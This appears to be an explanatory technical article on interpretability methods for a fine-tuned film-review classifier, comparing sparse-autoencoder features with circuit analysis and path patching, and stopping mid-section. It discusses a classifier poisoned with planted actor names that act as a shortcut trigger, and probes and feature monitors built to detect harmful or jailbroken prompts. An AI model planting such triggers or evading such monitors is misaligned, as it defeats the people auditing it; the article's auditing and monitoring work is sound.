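# Circuit analysis of a fine-tuned classifier when sparse features do not explain it

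## Two ways to take a classifier apart

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Developers usually build one by fine-tuning a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. They start with a transformer already trained on a large body of general text and train it further on a smaller set of labelled examples. The resulting classifier is often accurate, but nobody wrote its decision rule, and the rule it learned can be a bad one.

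Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for this rule inside the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. There are two main ways to do this for a classifier. One is to train a second, much simpler network that rewrites the classifier's internal vectors as combinations of a few recognisable features. The other, circuit analysis, is to trace how the classifier's own attention heads and MLP blocks produce the decision. Most people try the features first and use circuit analysis when the features don't explain the decision.

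In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They first inserted actors' names into a small share of the training reviews, so that one name always appeared with a positive label and another with a negative one. The classifier learned these associations, and the name alone could make it misclassify a review that it would otherwise have classified correctly.

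### From language model to classifier

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and updates these vectors layer by layer. A pretrained language model uses the final vectors to predict missing or upcoming words. Developers can make it output a class instead in one of two ways.

They can attach a new output layer with one score per class. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) studies a classifier of this type. It is a version of BERT, an older language model from Google, that sorts news articles into four topics by picking the one with the highest score. BERT-style classifiers compute their scores from the final vector of one special token, which gathers information about the whole sentence (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025, *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*).

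The alternative is to keep the language model's own output layer. Eshuijs and colleagues gave GPT-2 a prompt with the review and two options, A for negative and B for positive. At the last token, GPT-2 computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, but the researchers used only the logits of "A" and "B".

Either way, the decision between two classes comes down to a single number, the margin: the score of one class minus the score of its rival. If x is the final vector and w_A and w_B are the output layer's weight vectors for the two classes, then, leaving constants aside,

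margin = x · (w_A − w_B).

For a model that answers with label tokens, the margin is the logit difference. When the classifier chooses only between A and B, the probability of A is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)), so a margin of zero means an even split. Researchers prefer the margin to the probability partly because the margin is linear in x. Since x is a sum of several vectors, the margin is the sum of their separate contributions.

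### The residual stream

At each token position a transformer maintains a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the account of it on which much later work relies. Each layer consists of several attention heads followed by an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that processes every position separately. None of these parts overwrites the stream. Each computes an output from the stream and adds it back in. Write xₗ for the stream entering layer l, aₗₕ for the output of head h, and mₗ for the output of the MLP block. Then

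xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σₕ aₗₕ + mₗ.

The outputs of the heads in a layer also add up, although code usually stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. We can split this matrix into blocks, one per head, and multiply each head's result by its own block. These products add up to exactly the original output.

Applying the equation to each layer in turn shows that the final vector is the starting embedding plus everything the heads and MLP blocks added at that position. GPT-2 small, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) analyzes, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its final vector is the sum of 157 terms: 144 from heads, 12 from MLP blocks, and the embedding. The dot products of these terms with w_A − w_B add up to the margin.

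Just before the output layer, GPT-2 normalises the vector by an amount that depends on the whole sum. This rescales every term equally, so their relative shares stay the same, but the raw dot products are not on the right scale. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this and found that the corrections were complicated and barely changed the results.

A more serious limitation is that the 157 numbers cover only direct contributions. An early MLP block may have no direct effect on the output layer and still matter a great deal because a later head uses its output. Something like this almost has to happen in the film-review classifier, where the actor's name is in the middle of the review but the prediction is made at the last token. Only attention heads move information between positions, so at least one head must carry the name's influence forward. What that head carries may depend on earlier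 processing at the name's position.

### Rewriting a vector as features

The residual stream shows which part added what, but each addition is still a list of hundreds of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. A feature dictionary is an attempt to fix that. It is a learned set of directions, of which only a few are active at once, whose weighted sum approximates a given vector. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

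x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature. The coefficient fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation on input x, and it is zero for nearly all i. The vector b is a constant offset. The error term ε(x) is the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In the dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained on a small language model, it accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance.

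The usual way to learn such a dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one wide hidden layer, to reproduce the activations it receives as input. Training penalizes poor reconstruction, and it either penalizes using many features or caps how many can be active. Kerrigan and colleagues used a cap. Their SAE has 6,144 features for vectors of 768 numbers, and only 8 may be active on any token. To find out what a feature stands for, a person looks at the passages that activate it most. In the film-review classifier, one would hope to find a feature that is active on the planted actor's name and on little else.

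SAEs for classifiers differ in which tokens they are trained on. Kerrigan and colleagues trained theirs on the vectors of all tokens. Le Bail and colleagues trained theirs only on the token the model uses to predict the label, with sentences from the classifier's own dataset, because they wanted features of whole sentences rather than words.

An SAE describes a vector at one point in the network. It does not describe the computation that turned one vector into the next. For MLP blocks, a transcoder does. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to minimise

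‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁,

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, z(x) is the list of its feature activations, and λ sets how heavily training penalises activity. The input is what goes into the MLP block and the target is what comes out, so the transcoder is a sparse imitation of the block. (There are also cross-layer transcoders, which, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, learn to predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLP blocks as well.)

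A good imitation makes it possible to make general statements about how one feature affects another. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps to activate a later feature on one particular sentence. We cannot tell from an experiment on that sentence whether English surnames would have done the same. Between two transcoder features, however, the direct influence is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number, which comes from the weights alone and holds for every input.

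### Components, circuits and faithfulness

Circuit analysis works with the network's built-in components, which are attention heads, MLP blocks or, in an image model, convolution filters. To find out whether a component matters, researchers intervene on it and measure how the margin changes.

The crudest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with something uninformative. Zero, the obvious choice, is not a very good one, because later parts of the network may depend on the component's average output as a constant, and zero removes that too. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and switched to averages, which remove only what varies from input to input.

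A more targeted replacement comes from a counterfactual input, which differs from the original only in the property under study. For the film reviews, Eshuijs and colleagues used the same review with a neutral name in place of the planted one, matched in gender and number of tokens. They could then take a head's output from the neutral version, insert it into the run on the original, and measure how far the margin moved. This method is called activation patching. Because the two reviews differ only in the name, the change in the margin is due to the name. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer such replacements because more interpretability projects have used them. They also cite Chan and colleagues' 2022 argument that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes the network too far from the activations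 that can actually occur in it.

The choice of counterfactual largely defines the task, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Patching with only the name swapped finds the components that respond to the name, while patching with a whole review of the opposite sentiment finds the components that respond to sentiment, which may be quite different.

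A circuit is a subgraph of the network proposed to carry out a particular behaviour. Its nodes are components, and an edge runs from one component to another that uses its output. Edges can skip layers because anything added to the residual stream stays available to all later layers. Wang and colleagues note an older sense of the word, in which the nodes are features. Some recent work on dictionaries uses that sense.

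Someone who proposes a circuit owes a test of it, and the basic test is faithfulness: how much of the behaviour survives when the researcher replaces everything outside the circuit. Mueller and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the margin, N the full network, C the circuit on its own, and ∅ the network with every component replaced. Some invented figures may help. Suppose the review with the planted name gets a margin of 1.5 towards "negative", and the same review with a neutral name gets −0.5. The name is then worth 2 points. If the proposed circuit keeps its original values, everything else takes the neutral ones, and the margin comes to 0.9, the circuit has recovered 1.4 of the 2 points, a faithfulness of 0.7. The score can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that push the other way. Wang and colleagues found heads of exactly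 that sort in GPT-2 small.

### What each route can find out

Researchers use feature dictionaries to find out what information is present in the network, and component analysis to find out where the decision forms and how the information gets there. Mueller and colleagues divided their benchmark in much the same way, with one track for locating components and connections and another for turning hidden vectors into meaningful features. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark, in which entrants to the circuit track submit circuits or an importance score for each component, while entrants to the features track submit a location in the network and a method for decomposing the vectors there.

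If a dictionary trained at the last token of the film reviews contained a feature for the planted actor, that would be good evidence that information about the actor reaches the place where the classifier makes its verdict. It would not show which head moved the information there or whether the verdict depends on it. Kerrigan and colleagues rank features by how often the articles that activate them receive a given label, which is a correlation. Le Bail and colleagues go further and measure two separate properties. Completeness is the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same when the reconstruction replaces the original vector. Causality is how far the prediction shifts when one feature is switched off, and a feature that is easy to name can still fail this test.

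Component analysis has the opposite gap. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect of the name to a few late attention heads that draw on early MLP output. This shows which components carry the effect and how they connect, but not what those heads do on reviews without a planted name.

The two approaches overlap. Marks and colleagues trace cause and effect between SAE features, and Dunefsky and colleagues do so between transcoder features, so a good dictionary can also yield a causal route. But the route is limited by what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues have to include these error terms as nodes in their graphs, and if the error nodes carry much of the effect, much of the route is left unexplained.

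### Why features come first, and what falling back means

Most researchers would not start with heads and MLP blocks, and they have a serious argument. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories, argues that networks do not naturally divide along architectural lines. Single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, and whole layers are too coarse a unit. If this is right, "head 2 in layer 11 reacts to the actor" may be true but still describe the head poorly. Dictionaries were meant to supply better units. In January 2025, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* called them the most popular approach to the problem, but listed several doubts about them.

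The second reason is practical, and to my mind-free reading of the evidence it is the stronger one for anyone auditing a classifier.

A researcher can use a dictionary without suspecting a particular property in advance. Patching needs a counterfactual input, and to build one the researcher must already have a property in mind. Eshuijs and colleagues knew which names to swap because they had planted them. Someone who inherits a classifier from another team doesn't know which names to swap, and a feature that is unexpectedly active on one actor's name could be the first hint of a problem.

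Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as a cycle of breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. When a test fails, either the descriptions or the parts have to change. Falling back means changing the parts, by returning from the dictionary's features to the attention heads and MLP blocks.

This approach has the advantage that the components need no training and their outputs add up to the final vector with no error term. If the classifier relies on a direction that the dictionary missed, that direction still came from a component or the embedding, and patching can identify which. The drawbacks are that patching needs a well-chosen counterfactual and that the components are polysemantic, which is the problem that made dictionaries attractive. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the units that researchers use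 for causal explanations, treats the choice among them as dependent on the goal of the study, with a tradeoff between ease of interpretation and the amount of computation required.

No published study appears to have run the two routes in this order on a single fine-tuned classifier. The evidence for the fallback therefore comes from separate results on what dictionaries miss and on what circuit analysis has found in classifiers where nobody tried a dictionary first.

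## How a feature dictionary fails on a classifier

Suppose someone trains a sparse autoencoder on the film-review classifier and finds no features that explain the misclassified reviews. The information about the actor may be in the error term, or it may be spread across a dozen features, with too little in each to notice. The dictionary's training text may never have contained the planted name. Or a feature may look exactly right but have no effect on the classifier's output. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to know which one has occurred.

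Much of the evidence that feature dictionaries miss information comes from work on building new classifiers rather than explaining existing ones.

### Dictionaries as detectors

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal vectors to test whether they contain certain information. A dense probe uses every number in the vector, while a sparse probe uses only the activations of a few dictionary features. If the dictionary has a good feature for the concept, the sparse probe should do about as well as the dense one on data similar to the training set. It might even do better on unfamiliar data, because it is less able to fit accidental patterns.

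In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this on Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model. They trained probes to recognise prompts in which the user wants something harmful, whether or not the model would comply. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public collection with ordinary instructions from another. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying) to some prompts and gave others an instruction that made a harmful-looking request innocent, such as asking only for a word count. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections and used jailbreaks and instructions absent from training.

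The dense probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature was less accurate. Sparse probes with five or more features were almost as accurate as the dense probe on familiar data. Contrary to the team's prediction, they lost more accuracy than it did on the unfamiliar prompts.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They chose conditions in which sparse probes should have an advantage: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Their main comparison imitates a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation score. On average, adding SAE probes to the options did not improve the practitioner's results. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner would have picked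 an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered the average test score.

Probes trained on features do sometimes outperform probes trained on raw activations. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary 2024 report from Anthropic, trained both kinds to recognise prompts about biological weapons. Features matched or slightly beat raw activations on machine-written prompts, but not on prompts written by people. On prompts translated into other languages or encoded as strings of characters, the feature-based probe had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw-activation probe 0.90. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that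 features of GPT-4o's activations beat the raw activations at detecting harassment, violence and false answers.

The set-ups differ mainly in which tokens the probes could use. Kantamneni's main experiments used only the last token. Bricken's and Tillman's best results came from max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. This suits features because the only evidence in a long prompt may be a feature that is active on one word. Individual coordinates of raw activations mean little, so max-pooling doesn't suit them, and Tillman and Mossing found that it made raw probes worse. A pooled feature probe therefore uses the whole prompt, while the raw probe it is compared with uses one token.

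Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. When they gave the raw activations a similar advantage, using a probe that learns which tokens to weight, the share fell to 8.7 percent. In the DeepMind experiment, pooling hardly helped, perhaps because Gemma already gathers the information about harm at the token that ends the user's turn.

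Sentiment, the task closest to the film-review classifier, is the exception in Tillman and Mossing's results. With few training examples, pooled features did worse than last-token probes, probably because most of the signal is already at the last token and pooling adds noise from the rest of the review. The favourable results on other tasks are therefore of little use for a classifier that predicts from the last token. Even on moderation, the pooled probes generalised worse than raw ones in two of four tests that trained on one kind of text and tested on another.

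### Detecting a concept and explaining a classifier

This result is less worrying than it first appears for someone who only wants to explain a classifier. In the comments on the DeepMind post, Marks, who led *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. The DeepMind team partly agreed, and wrote that they had become less sure that probes on an ideal SAE should outperform dense ones. But they still counted the gap against SAEs, because a dictionary containing the right concept should at least have nearly matched the dense probes.

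More important for an audit, a reader of the post pointed out that the network may have learned a concept of harm that usually, but not always, matches the benchmark's labels.

A dictionary that faithfully captures the network's concept can predict the labels less well than a probe trained on them and still be the better guide to what the network does. The probe is trained to predict the correct label, but an explanation has to account for the classifier's margin, even when the margin favors the wrong label. When the film-review classifier labels a glowing review negative because of a name, a feature that detects the review's true sentiment does not explain the mistake.

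So if probes on a dictionary's features do worse than dense probes, that is weak evidence that the dictionary cannot explain a classifier. In the DeepMind work, however, Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction, and these did slightly worse than probes on the original vectors. This result does apply to classifiers, because it means the features together were missing some of the information about harm, and a classifier could have been using it.

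Features have also helped to explain classifiers that take raw activations as input. Bricken and colleagues noticed that one feature pushed their feature-based probe towards "harmless" and was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics. They wrote three endings in that style and attached each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the feature-based probe and the raw-activation probe classified almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. In a post about their study, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels report that they eventually found similar flaws in their datasets with ordinary probes, but that finding them with features was considerably easier.

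### When the error term carries the decision

In the dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained, the error term held at most 15 percent of the variance, which sounds harmless. It may not be. Write x̂ for the reconstruction, ε for the error and w for w_A − w_B, the direction that the output layer uses to compute the margin. At the final vector, leaving normalisation aside,

margin = x̂ · w + ε · w.

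An SAE's training penalises errors equally in all directions, so errors along w get no extra weight. If only 1 percent of the variance in x lies along w, an error term with 5 percent of the variance could contain everything the classifier's decision depends on.

An exploratory experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests how large the effect can be. The model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate". Replacing the last token's error terms with their averages in all but the last two layers cuts faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring the original values of about 25 features around layers 18 and 19 raises it back to about 0.8. One plausible reading is that the earlier error terms hold intermediate results, which the network later turns into something the dictionary can represent. The work is preliminary and covers only one grammatical task, but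 it is a good reason not to judge a dictionary at a single layer.

Finding information in the error term does not show that the decision depends on it. Bricken and colleagues trained a probe on the error term alone, and it did about as well as probes on the features or the raw activations. They suspect that their training penalty slightly shrinks every feature's activation, leaving some of each feature in the error term. If so, the error term would duplicate information already in the features.

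### When the dictionary comes from another model or other text

A dictionary trained on the base model may represent the fine-tuned classifier's activations poorly, though reusing it avoids the compute needed to train a new one. Fine-tuning changes the activation on a given text from x to x + δ. The old dictionary can represent δ only to the extent that its existing features point in that direction, and the rest goes into the error term. Text unlike the dictionary's training text causes a similar problem even when the model is the same, because learning a feature for a concept that is rare in the training text does little to reduce the reconstruction error, so the concept may never get one.

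Smith and colleagues at DeepMind suspected this problem in their own experiment, because they had trained their original dictionaries on the chat model's activations on web-style text formatted as user prompts, rather than on real conversations. Training on conversations improved the single-feature probes substantially, whether the team trained a new dictionary or continued training an existing one, but the probes still performed worse than the dense probe. Oddly, adding the harmful-intent prompts to the dictionary's training data made no clear difference, though the team warns that their measurements may be too noisy to detect one.

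A base-model dictionary seems to be a reasonable starting point. When the DeepMind team continued training on conversations, dictionaries from the base model were slightly easier to interpret than those from the chat model, as long as the team kept all the old features. Tillman and Mossing also started with the base model, training on 136 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4o base and then on 7.7 billion from the chat version. The resulting dictionary beat raw activations on three of their four tasks. Bricken and colleagues warn that the dictionary's training text must include the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's if the model was trained with them, and leave them out otherwise.

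All of this evidence concerns chat models. Fine-tuning for classification is narrower, which could make transfer easier if the network changes little, or harder if it discards information it doesn't need to predict the labels. Kerrigan et al. and Le Bail et al. avoided the question by training their dictionaries on the classifier's own activations, which is the safer choice when the classifier is small.

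### When several features share one concept

Dictionaries often divide a concept more finely than a person would. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identifies English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was narrower than its description and was not active on the French phrase at all. Removing features that looked irrelevant from the sparse probe raised the score by only 0.02 to 0.05 on this task and one other, far less than translation had lowered it, so reliance on irrelevant features explains only a small part of the drop.

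Absorption is a less obvious version of the problem. A feature that is active on words beginning with E may stay inactive on "elephant" because the dictionary also has an elephant feature, which already encodes the first letter. SAE training penalises active features, so activating one feature incurs a smaller penalty than activating two. Anyone who interprets the general feature as "begins with E" will find unexplained gaps.

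The same letter task shows how this can mislead a circuit analysis. In Gemma 2B, two features from a layer-5 dictionary have by far the largest average effect on the answer "E" across 5,000 prompts, so a small circuit would keep those two. Yet on about a fifth of the prompts, some other feature matters more than either. Looking for features that resemble the main two doesn't help, because the overlooked feature had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with one of them in only 6 percent of these cases, compared with nearly a quarter for features in general. The cause may be absorption, but it may also be backup features that take over when the main ones are inactive.

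### When a feature follows the topic and not the class

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a sentiment probe on Gemma 2 2B with sentences from film reviews, then used cross-layer transcoders to trace which features produced the probe's score. The most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases. But it was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably detects that the text is a review rather than whether the reviewer liked the film.

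A feature that is equally active on a positive and a negative review can easily top a ranking by contribution to the score. Its contribution is fᵢ(vᵢ · w), which is large whenever the feature is strongly active and vᵢ points along w. But this contribution is the same for both reviews, so it adds nothing to the difference between their scores.

The next candidates were better but imperfect. One was active on superlatives of praise, even when they were only part of a name. Another was active on expressions of surprise, regret and suspicion, and leaned negative. Palit and colleagues suggest that sentiment in reviews depends on whole sentences, with their negations and metaphors, so a list of features recovers only part of it. However, they explained a probe on Gemma, a general language model. A probe's score has the same mathematical form as a classifier's margin, but fine-tuning adapts a network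 to its output layer, and Gemma was not adapted to this probe, so a fine-tuned classifier might have cleaner sentiment features.

Their other main experiment is relevant to classifiers that answer with label tokens. For each prompt, they found the features that contribute to a concept probe and the features that contribute to the next token. Ablating the features that mattered only to a toxicity probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any next token. Ablating the features that mattered only to the next token changed it every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where ablating the probe's features changed a quarter of the tokens. Still, the features behind a model's representation of sentiment may not be the ones that make it answer "A" or "B".

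### When a feature predicts the label without causing it

Correlation can mislead even when a feature separates the classes well. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished machine-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82 and was active mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, the machine-written texts ended with a full stop more often than the human ones.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why no amount of evidence from natural inputs can establish what a feature does. In their simplest example, an activation has two coordinates that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing that coordinate does not affect the output. More generally, natural inputs vary the activation only in certain directions, so two networks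 can produce the same outputs on all those inputs and still respond differently to an intervention that moves the activation in a new direction.

What predicts an intervention is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. If an intervention adds Δ(H) to the activation H, and F is the output, its average effect is approximately

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)].

Guo and his co-authors compared this estimate with probe-based predictions on four language models, using tasks such as factual recall and simple arithmetic. When ablating a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and the probe in 17 to 35 percent. The probe scored below chance partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong.

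Many of those predictions of no change arose because the probe used only the last token. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a real estimated effect that the probe missed almost completely, and nearly all of these features were never active at that token. The planted actor's name would pose the same problem, because a feature for it could be active only at the name, influence the verdict, and never appear in a dictionary trained at the last token.

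### Finding out which failure has occurred

The experiments above suggest four checks, best done in order. The checks require the classifier, the dictionary and a set of matched inputs, such as reviews with the planted name and the same reviews with a neutral name.

1. Insert the reconstruction and measure the margin again. Le Bail and colleagues count how often the predicted label survives, but a margin can shrink a long way before the label flips. It is also important to measure the suspicious inputs separately. If only a few reviews in a thousand contain the planted name, the dictionary can lose the name completely and barely affect the average. A useful control is to add random noise of the same length as the error term to the original activation. If that shifts the margin just as much, the later layers may be reacting to the disturbance rather than to missing information.

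2. Measure how much of the effect is in the error term. Write x for the activation on the review with the planted name and x′ for the activation on the neutral version. At the final vector, again leaving normalisation aside, the error term's share of the effect is

   share = ((ε − ε′) · w) / ((x − x′) · w).

At earlier layers the margin is no longer linear in the activation, so the researcher has to patch. In the earlier invented example, the name contributed 2 points of margin. Suppose that setting only the error term to its neutral value removes 1.3 points, and setting only the features to theirs removes 0.5. The dictionary then misses most of the effect. The two numbers need not add up to 2, because later layers can combine their inputs nonlinearly. The verb experiment is a reason to repeat this at several layers. It also shows that ratios become unstable on prompts where the margin is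 close to zero. Excluding such prompts lowered the average faithfulness of one circuit from 0.83 to 0.53.

3. Ablate the top features and compare the result with ablating random ones. The random features should be active about as often and as strongly as the top ones, since removing anything large will disturb the network. The ranking should come from gradients or from direct ablation, for the reasons that Guo and colleagues give, and the ablation should cover every token position and leave the error term in place. If the top features do no better than random ones, the ranking has probably picked up the topic or a mere correlate of the label. If ablating ten features has little effect and ablating two hundred has a large one, the concept is probably split.

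4. Test the dictionary's coverage on the classifier's own data. Reconstruction error should be about as low there as on the dictionary's training text, in every class and in the suspicious subset. Then train one dense probe on the original vectors and another on the reconstructions to detect the property in question, here the planted name. If the first succeeds and the second fails, the dictionary lacks the information. If both succeed but no small set of features does, the information is there and many features share it.

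Training the dictionary further on the classifier's activations can remedy poor coverage and takes fairly little compute. If the error term still accounts for most of the effect when the first two checks are rerun, relabelling the features won't help, and it makes sense to examine the attention heads and MLP blocks that produced the activation.

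## Path patching: following a decision through the network

Activation patching is the simplest way to trace a decision. In the film-review classifier, it involves running the review with the planted name while replacing one component's output with the output that component produces on the neutral version. If the margin moves, the component carries some of the name's effect.

To compare components, it helps to express each one's effect as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, do. If m is the margin,

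effect = (m(patched) − m(original)) / (m(counterfactual) − m(original)).

In this example with invented numbers, the margin is the positive score minus the negative score. A favourable review that contains the name tied to negative reviews has a margin of −1.0, so the classifier calls it negative. The same review with a neutral name has a margin of +1.0. Replacing the output of one late attention head with its value from the neutral version raises the first margin from −1.0 to 0.2. That change of 1.2 is 60 percent of the 2.0 difference between the two versions, so the head's effect is 60 percent.

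That figure doesn't show how the head exerts its influence. The head's output goes into the residual stream, where the output layer and every later component can use it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot distinguish: component A affects the output only through component B, or A affects the output directly and B also uses A's signal to boost or dampen the result. Path patching was invented to separate cases like these.

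### The algorithm

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching while studying how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of them. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. Their counterfactual inputs used the same sentence with three unrelated names, so there was no correct answer.

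Path patching needs a sender, which is the head under study, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the final vector or one of the inputs to a later head. The procedure is:

1. Run the network on the original input and on the counterfactual input, and store all the activations.
2. Run the original input again with the sender's output taken from the counterfactual run. Hold every other attention head at its original value, but recompute the MLP blocks and the normalisation.
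3. During this run, record the input that each receiver would now get.
4. Run the original input one last time with the sender back to normal and nothing held fixed, but insert the recorded inputs at the receivers. Everything after the receivers updates as usual.
5. Compare the margin with its original value, and average the change over many pairs of inputs. Wang and colleagues used more than 200.

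Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every path through them. The last run then shows how the altered input changes the receivers' output.

In this version, "direct" means only that no other attention head lies on the route. The sender's signal can still pass through MLP blocks on its way to the receiver. Wang and colleagues were studying heads, so this suited them, but someone who wants to know what the MLP blocks do should hold those fixed too. The direct effect on the margin then needs no extra runs. If a is the head's original output at the last token and a′ its counterfactual output, the margin changes by

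(a′ − a) · (w_A − w_B),

leaving normalisation aside, where w_A and w_B are the output layer's weights for the two classes.

### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose that in the invented example the researcher patches only the head's direct path to the output, and the margin rises from −1.0 to −0.4. The direct effect is 0.6 out of 2.0, or 30 percent. The indirect effect, which reaches the output through later components, is the other 30 percent only if the two effects add.

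We write m(d, i) for the margin, where d is 1 if the output layer receives the head's counterfactual value and i is 1 if the later components receive it. The three known values are m(0, 0) = −1.0, m(1, 0) = −0.4 and m(1, 1) = 0.2. Subtracting the direct effect from the total gives m(1, 1) − m(1, 0), which is what the indirect routes contribute once the direct path has changed. The indirect effect on its own is m(0, 1) − m(0, 0), but nobody has measured m(0, 1) yet. If it were −0.2, the indirect effect would be 40 percent, and the direct and indirect effects would sum to 70 percent, compared with a total effect of 60 percent.

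Whether a head's direct and indirect effects add up to its total effect depends on the set-up. If the direct path excludes MLP blocks and the output layer is linear, the margin is a sum of contributions, so the effects add exactly apart from the final normalisation. If the direct path includes MLP blocks, a late block may receive the head's signal both directly and through another head, and its response to both together may not equal the sum of its responses to each. A nonlinear layer just before the class scores can also stop the effects from adding. Later components can also compensate for a change, which may make the total effect smaller than the direct one.

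The vocabulary can confuse readers who know causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that these methods come from. In that field, "direct" and "indirect" describe effects of the input, so the whole 60 percent is an indirect effect of the name on the verdict, through this head.

### Working backwards from the output

Path patching traces a circuit backward from the end. The researcher first takes the final vector as the receiver and tests each head as the sender. The heads with a large effect become the receivers for the next round, with earlier components as the senders.

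From the second round on, the researcher has to choose which of a head's inputs to patch. At position t, a head's output is

output(t) = Σⱼ αₜⱼ W xⱼ, where αₜⱼ is proportional to exp(qₜ · kⱼ).

The sum runs over the positions j that the head can attend to. The weight αₜⱼ is the amount of attention on position j, and it depends on how well the query qₜ, computed at position t, matches the key kⱼ, computed at position j. The value W xⱼ is the content that the head copies from position j. Queries, keys and values are all computed from the residual stream, so an earlier component can change what the head copies by affecting the values, or where it copies from by affecting the queries or keys.

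In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that push the output towards the correct name by attending to it and copying it. Their values looked like simple copies of the names, so the researchers patched through their queries to find out why they attend to "Mary" and not "John". This led to four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching those four shifted the copying heads' attention towards "John", so they normally steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. Patching through the values of these four led to earlier heads that detect the repetition. Two of those match repeated sequences, and patching through their keys led to heads in layers 2 and 4 that attend to the previous token. The finished circuit has 26 heads.

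Eshuijs and colleagues took the same first two steps in the film-review classifier. They found the late heads by patching directly to the label scores, then found the MLP blocks that feed those heads by patching through the heads' values. Patching through the keys led to similar components. This makes sense if the early processing of an actor's name affects both whether the late heads attend to it and what they copy from it. A circuit search that covers only attention heads would be a poor choice for this classifier because it would miss the MLP blocks.

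Wang and colleagues judged by inspection which effects were large enough to follow. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) automate the choice by keeping a head only if its effect exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations, between 1 and 2.5 in their tests, with a stricter limit in early layers. They also drop a round if no head in it has an effect above a minimum size. Without this minimum, the search would always find and follow some head that stands out slightly from the rest.

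### Testing many paths at once

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method from one sender and its receivers to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. Written out in full, with a separate label for each appearance of the input, it computes

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

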